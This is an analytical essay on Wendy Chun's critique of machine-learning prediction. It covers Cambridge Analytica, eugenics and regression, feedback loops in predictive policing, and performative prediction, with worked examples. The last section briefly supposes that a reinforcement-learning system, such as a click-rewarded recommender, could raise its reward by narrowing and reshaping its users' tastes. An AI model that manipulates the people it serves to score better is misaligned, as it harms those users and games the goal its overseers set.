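Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, claimed to have used such predictions to persuade people. It obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app built by the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan. The firm said that "psychographics", or personality profiling, had overtaken the crude practice of sending the same message to all women or all African Americans. Chun adds that it claimed to have found proxies for people's race, sexuality and politics, such as a preference for American cars, which marked a possible Trump voter. Its advertisements were supposed to lead people "down the rabbit hole" from one site to the next until their views changed.

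The low accuracy of the predictions casts doubt on the grander claims. Using the correlations from the meta-analysis, and assuming that errors on different traits are independent, a model would place a person on the correct side of the average for all five traits only about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. This is far from knowing each voter's mind, though an advertiser can still profit from a small advantage across millions of people.

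Britain's Information Commissioner, who investigated the firm, reported to Parliament in 2020 that it had mostly used widely available methods. Internal messages showed that some of the firm's staff doubted the accuracy of its results and worried that it was overselling them. The investigation examined the use of personal data and did not test whether anyone had voted differently.

Some evidence suggests that matching advertisements to personality can work. In 2017 Sandra Matz, Kosinski and colleagues reported that Facebook advertisements matched to people's extraversion or openness brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software chooses which users in a target group see each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Buying cosmetics or downloading a game is also a much smaller step than changing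 one's vote. Chun leaves open how often such predictions work, writing that they do so "if and when they do" by sorting people into groups of similar users. Her argument about the firm's intentions does not depend on whether its methods worked.

### Stability without heredity

Nothing in Kosinski's procedure refers to genes. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used an established machine-learning method to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. That is the same as Kosinski's figure for openness, although income depends on a person's job, employer and local economy. Kosinski and colleagues also predicted, with 60% accuracy, whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user was 21, which is a fact about the parents' lives.

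The models do need the relation between likes and a trait to hold from the time researchers collect the data until someone uses the prediction. For an advertiser this may be a few months, and the firm can refit the model when tastes change, so people can learn and change a good deal without spoiling its forecasts. Pearson's programme depended on traits persisting from parents to children, with schooling, wages and what people learned having little effect on the next generation.

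Chun asks how a worldview in which intelligence "could only be bred" became the basis for machine learning. That worldview is not the basis for the regression models, which inherited some of the biometricians' mathematics without their theory of heredity. Her claim does apply to psychologists who regard personality traits as purely biological, and to anyone who treats a predicted score as a person's fixed nature. An employer who rejects applicants for low predicted conscientiousness, based on a correlation of about 0.3, treats a weak guess about their present habits as a judgement of what they can become.

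A more defensible version of the claim is that predictive machine learning treats people as stable without identifying what keeps them so. Someone's income may stay low because of poor health, a lack of schooling or employers who discriminate, and a model fitted to Facebook likes would give the same forecast in each case. Anyone who takes that forecast as a measure of ability repeats the mistake Pearson made in his study of siblings.

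## Learning from past data and acting on predictions

A statistician could accept all of this history and still see no reason to distrust regression today. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging an idea by its origin instead of its merits. The biologist Jerry Coyne raises this objection in *The ideologues* (2022), a post on Why Evolution Is True that replies to Clayton's Nautilus article. Coyne thinks Clayton has the history wrong, but adds that even if the founders of statistics had devised their tests to promote racism, it would not follow that scientists should stop using them. A commenter on the post compares the critics' reasoning to calling knives evil because people can kill with them. In his later essay, at least, Clayton asks only that people handle correlations more cautiously than the inventors of correlation intended.

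In *Who Shall and Shall Not Have a Place in the World?*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2025) answers the objection with an example. In 1894 a prison doctor, M. V. Ball, and a statistician, Frederick Hoffman, argued over the higher death rates of Black prisoners. Hoffman took the rates as proof of inherited weakness, while Ball blamed poverty and living conditions. The figures alone could not settle the matter, and most experts sided with Hoffman because they already believed in a racial hierarchy. Hu concludes that nobody can separate statistical results from the assumptions that researchers bring to them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks statistics need no interpretation, but it does not depend on correlation's origins in eugenics.

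Chun's own reply, on page 52, is that correlation works by matching the future to "a highly curated past". Calling her argument a genetic fallacy does not refute this claim, because the claim is about present practice and has to be tested by looking at how prediction works.

### Links through institutions and ideas

Other writers connect eugenics to computing without relying on the mathematics. In *Predatory Data*, Chan (2025) compares the anti-immigration and eugenics movements of the nineteenth century with present-day surveillance, and emphasises the role of "dominant knowledge institutions". Publishers Weekly's review of the book describes one of her cases, in which officials kept the Chinese residents of Downieville, a California mining town, under surveillance from 1890 to 1930 because they believed the community had "hereditary vices".

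Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) focus on ideology. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's summary of their paper, they trace the "normative framework" behind much of the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to eugenics. TESCREAL is their acronym for transhumanism and several related outlooks popular in Silicon Valley. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative.

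Neither argument depends on regression having eugenic roots, and neither is evidence that regression retains anything from eugenics. A company could hold every belief on Gebru and Torres's list while using methods that owe nothing to Galton, and a hospital that rejects all of those beliefs could use regression every day. There is also a risk of committing the genetic fallacy here, since a belief's origins in eugenics don't determine whether it is wrong.

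### Testing a model on the past

Suppose two districts, A and B, each have 20 offences a week. Police patrol A for 40 hours a week and B for 20, and they record one offence for every five hours of patrol, so they record 8 offences a week in A and 4 in B. An analyst fits a model to nine months of these records and holds out the next three months for testing.

| Weekly prediction for A and B | Squared errors against the records | Total |
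|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4, the recorded numbers | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 6, an equal split | 4 + 4 | 8 |
| 20 and 20, the true numbers | 144 + 256 | 400 |

The model that reproduces the effect of the patrols gets a perfect score, while the model that best matches reality gets the lowest. More data of the same kind would not help, because the same patrols shaped all of it.

The winning model correctly predicts how many offences the police will record, and the mistake is to read its output as the amount of crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) draws this distinction for COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The paper concludes that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of re-arrest but biased as a measure of reoffending.

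*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, recommends more confidence in studies of outcomes that depend less on policing, such as whether a defendant turns up in court. A court's attendance records are a fairly good guide to who attended, though not to why the others stayed away, so Chun is too sweeping when she writes at the end of her book that "our current archives can never serve as 'ground truth'".

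Malik, whose work Chun recommends, warns in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020) that testing a model on parts of a single dataset can make it look more reliable than it is. But Malik attributes many such problems to people using machine learning on its own, and thinks experiments and interviews could make up for them. In the example, the city could patrol both districts equally for a month, or ask residents which crimes they had suffered. Malik's view is less pessimistic than Chun's, since it treats the curated past as a fault of common practice that analysts can correct.

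### Predictions that change what they predict

Chun argues that predictions help to produce the future. In The New Inquiry's *Reimagining Networks*, she says of machine-learning programs that "their predictions are correct because they program the future". Her example is a lender that denies people credit because of their past behaviour, or that of people "like" them, and so affects their future.

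Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict, as when a bank expects a borrower to default, charges more interest, and thereby makes default likelier. Analysts normally look for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. Here the population depends on the model, so the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

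PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the population that results when people act on that model. Z is one case from this population, ℓ is the model's error on it, and E means the average. A model is performatively optimal if its performative risk is as low as possible. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its use produces. Retraining a stable model on that data therefore leaves it unchanged.

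Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. Their formulas also apply to two equally large groups of borrowers, where 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default if the bank charged everyone the same interest rate. Suppose the bank instead sets interest by predicted risk, and every 10 percentage points a prediction is above or below 50% raises or lowers the actual default rate by 2 points.

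| Model | Higher-risk group: predicted, actual | Lower-risk group: predicted, actual | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old records | 70%, 74% | 30%, 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75%, 75% | 25%, 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83%, 77% | 17%, 23% | 0.183 |

If the bank keeps retraining, its prediction for the higher-risk group goes from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at 75%. The stable model is exactly right, although the bank itself caused five percentage points of the default rate. The optimal model exaggerates the risks, but it has the lowest average error because it widens the gap between the groups' default rates, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict.

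So Chun is right that a prediction can be accurate because people acted on it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds that predictors can shape outcomes while making predictions that no efficient test could tell apart from what happens. But acting on a prediction can also counteract it. If the same bank offered help to risky borrowers, and this lowered defaults as strongly as high interest had raised them, the stable predictions would be about 67% and 33%, closer together than in the old records.

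A model can even harm people and appear to perform better as a result, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the end-stage cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so doctors stop treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. These patients now die sooner, so the model distinguishes them from the others more successfully than before.

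### Feedback in policing

The two districts can get stuck in a similar way. If the city divides its 60 patrol hours in proportion to recorded offences, A again gets 40 hours and B gets 20, and the records remain at 8 and 4. The unequal patrols can continue indefinitely even though the districts have the same amount of crime.

PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur, adapted a method for forecasting earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) cites an explanation that the method suits earthquakes better than crime because "you have seismographs everywhere", whereas police find more crime where they look for it.

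Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated predictive policing using Baltimore's crime records. Each day the simulation assigned 40 or 400 officers to neighbourhoods according to predicted crime. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the neighbourhood, so two officers had a 75% chance. The next day's predictions drew on new records of only the crimes that officers detected, except in four of the eight set-ups, where residents also reported a random 40% of crimes. The researchers compared PredPol with "hot spots" policing, which maps where past crimes were densest.

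Over 300 days, PredPol's patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight set-ups. Patrols also became more unequal in six set-ups with hot-spot maps based on the previous month's crimes, and in three with maps based on at least a year's crimes. Yet PredPol was on average the most accurate method in seven set-ups, and in five it had the smallest gap between the shares of police sent to Black and White neighbourhoods. PredPol moved officers towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards White ones when it used records of all crimes. In an earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, Kristian Lum and William Isaac had found that officers would concentrate on poor and minority neighbourhoods.

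The Baltimore results support Chun's claim that predictions create feedback loops, but not the expectation that predictions will always reinforce the existing racial order. The results also suggest that the simpler method the software replaced has the same flaw. However, the simulation treats the city's records as a complete list of crimes and assumes that patrols don't deter anyone, so predictions could drift differently in practice.

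There is less evidence from actual policing. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Jeffrey Brantingham and others that compared days when an algorithm chose the hot spots with days when human analysts did. The trial found no significant racial difference in arrests, but it did not track the long-term effects of feedback. Relying on victims' reports would not remove the problem either. In simulations of Bogotá by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues, models predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to call the police.

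### Influence without control

Clayton points out that nobody can predict from correlation alone what an intervention will do. An army that knows how height and hat size are correlated can order a hat for a recruit based on height. Eugenicists could not learn from such records what their programmes would do, because nobody had tried them.

The district records have the same limitation. One model predicts 8 offences in A and 4 in B, whatever the police do. Another predicts one recorded offence for every five hours of patrol. Both score perfectly on the held-out test because the patrols never changed. If the city now patrols each district for 30 hours, the first model still predicts 8 and 4, while the second correctly predicts 6 and 6, numbers that appear nowhere in the records. A model that learns a relation from past data can therefore predict outcomes that differ from past ones. But the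 analyst has to know which relation will still hold when the patrols change, and may have to change them to find out.

The phrase "program the future" is therefore misleading, because a programmer usually knows what a program is supposed to do. A bank can cause defaults with its interest rates while believing it has only predicted them. Predictions can greatly change the future without giving their users the control that eugenicists wanted.

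### Predictions as warnings

Chun proposes treating these predictions the way people treat climate forecasts, as warnings to act on. In the New Inquiry interview, she says she would use COMPAS scores as historical evidence that the penal system is biased, in order to change the system.

When people act on a warning and prevent what it predicted, the prediction turns out wrong, so anyone who adopts Chun's proposal has to stop judging models by accuracy alone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about medicine. If doctors give effective treatment to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, and the model appears less accurate. They also prove, for their setting, that if a model's predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model was useless for their decisions because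 it changed nothing.

The comparison with climate science is weaker for decisions about what to do. Climate models include the physics of the atmosphere, so scientists can use them to estimate what lower emissions would achieve. A model fitted to arrest records has no comparable account of how crime or policing works. If it predicts 8 offences in A and 4 in B, one official might send more police to A, while another might suspect that the difference comes from uneven patrols and even them out. They would need information from outside the model, here the patrol hours, to tell who is right. Amazon's hiring program is a better example for Chun because it took points off résumés that contained the word "women", which is hard to explain except by past discrimination. The COMPAS scores combine differences in behaviour with differences in policing, and no one can tell from the scores alone how much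 is due to each.

Galloway has doubts about the book's theory of power. Chun criticises the belief that people become free by defying norms, because technology companies now profit from users who stand out. Yet in Galloway's reading, Chun "ends up favoring the Big-Brother theory of power", in which a dominant authority imposes norms and authentic difference escapes them. Galloway is drawn to theories in which power is dispersed.

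The feedback loops give this criticism some support. Nobody in the Baltimore simulation wants unequal policing, and the imaginary bank only tries to reduce its errors. Chun's claim in the introduction that "escape for the few and misery for the majority are goals, not unfortunate errors" needs evidence of intention, which such loops cannot provide. But banks and police departments decide to act on the scores, so someone is still responsible for the harm even if no one intended it.

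### Language models and reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of existing text. Chun's argument applies directly at this stage. If the text is full of prejudice, a model that reproduces the prejudice will predict held-out passages better than one that does not.

Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward doesn't have to depend on how closely an answer resembles anything from the past. In November 2026, as Sophie Huiberts reported that month in "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!", OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that you can always get from one corner of a high-dimensional shape to another along fairly few edges. The disproof passed Lean,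 a program that checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic, whether or not anyone has written a similar proof before.

Chun writes that learning-based recommender systems, including those that use neural networks, "restrict the future to the past". That claim does not apply to a system that can produce a correct proof nobody had found. Clayton remarked in 2024 that an AI without an understanding of causality could never be useful for solving novel logic puzzles, and that also looks doubtful now.

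There is no equivalent of Lean for scoring people. An employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so it has to rely on records of the people it hired. Chun's objections to the hiring program also apply when an employer asks a language model to rank applicants, even if a checker can catch the same model's mistakes when it writes a proof.

Reinforcement learning also makes Chun's worry about control more serious. Perdomo and colleagues note that any problem of performative prediction can be recast as a reinforcement learning problem. A reinforcement learning system searches for the highest reward in a world that its own actions help to create. In the bank example, this corresponds to the optimal model, which gained by pushing borrowers further apart. A recommender rewarded for clicks could similarly do better by making its users' tastes narrower and easier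 to satisfy. Such a system depends less on past records than an ordinary predictive model does, but it can improve its results more by changing the people it deals with.
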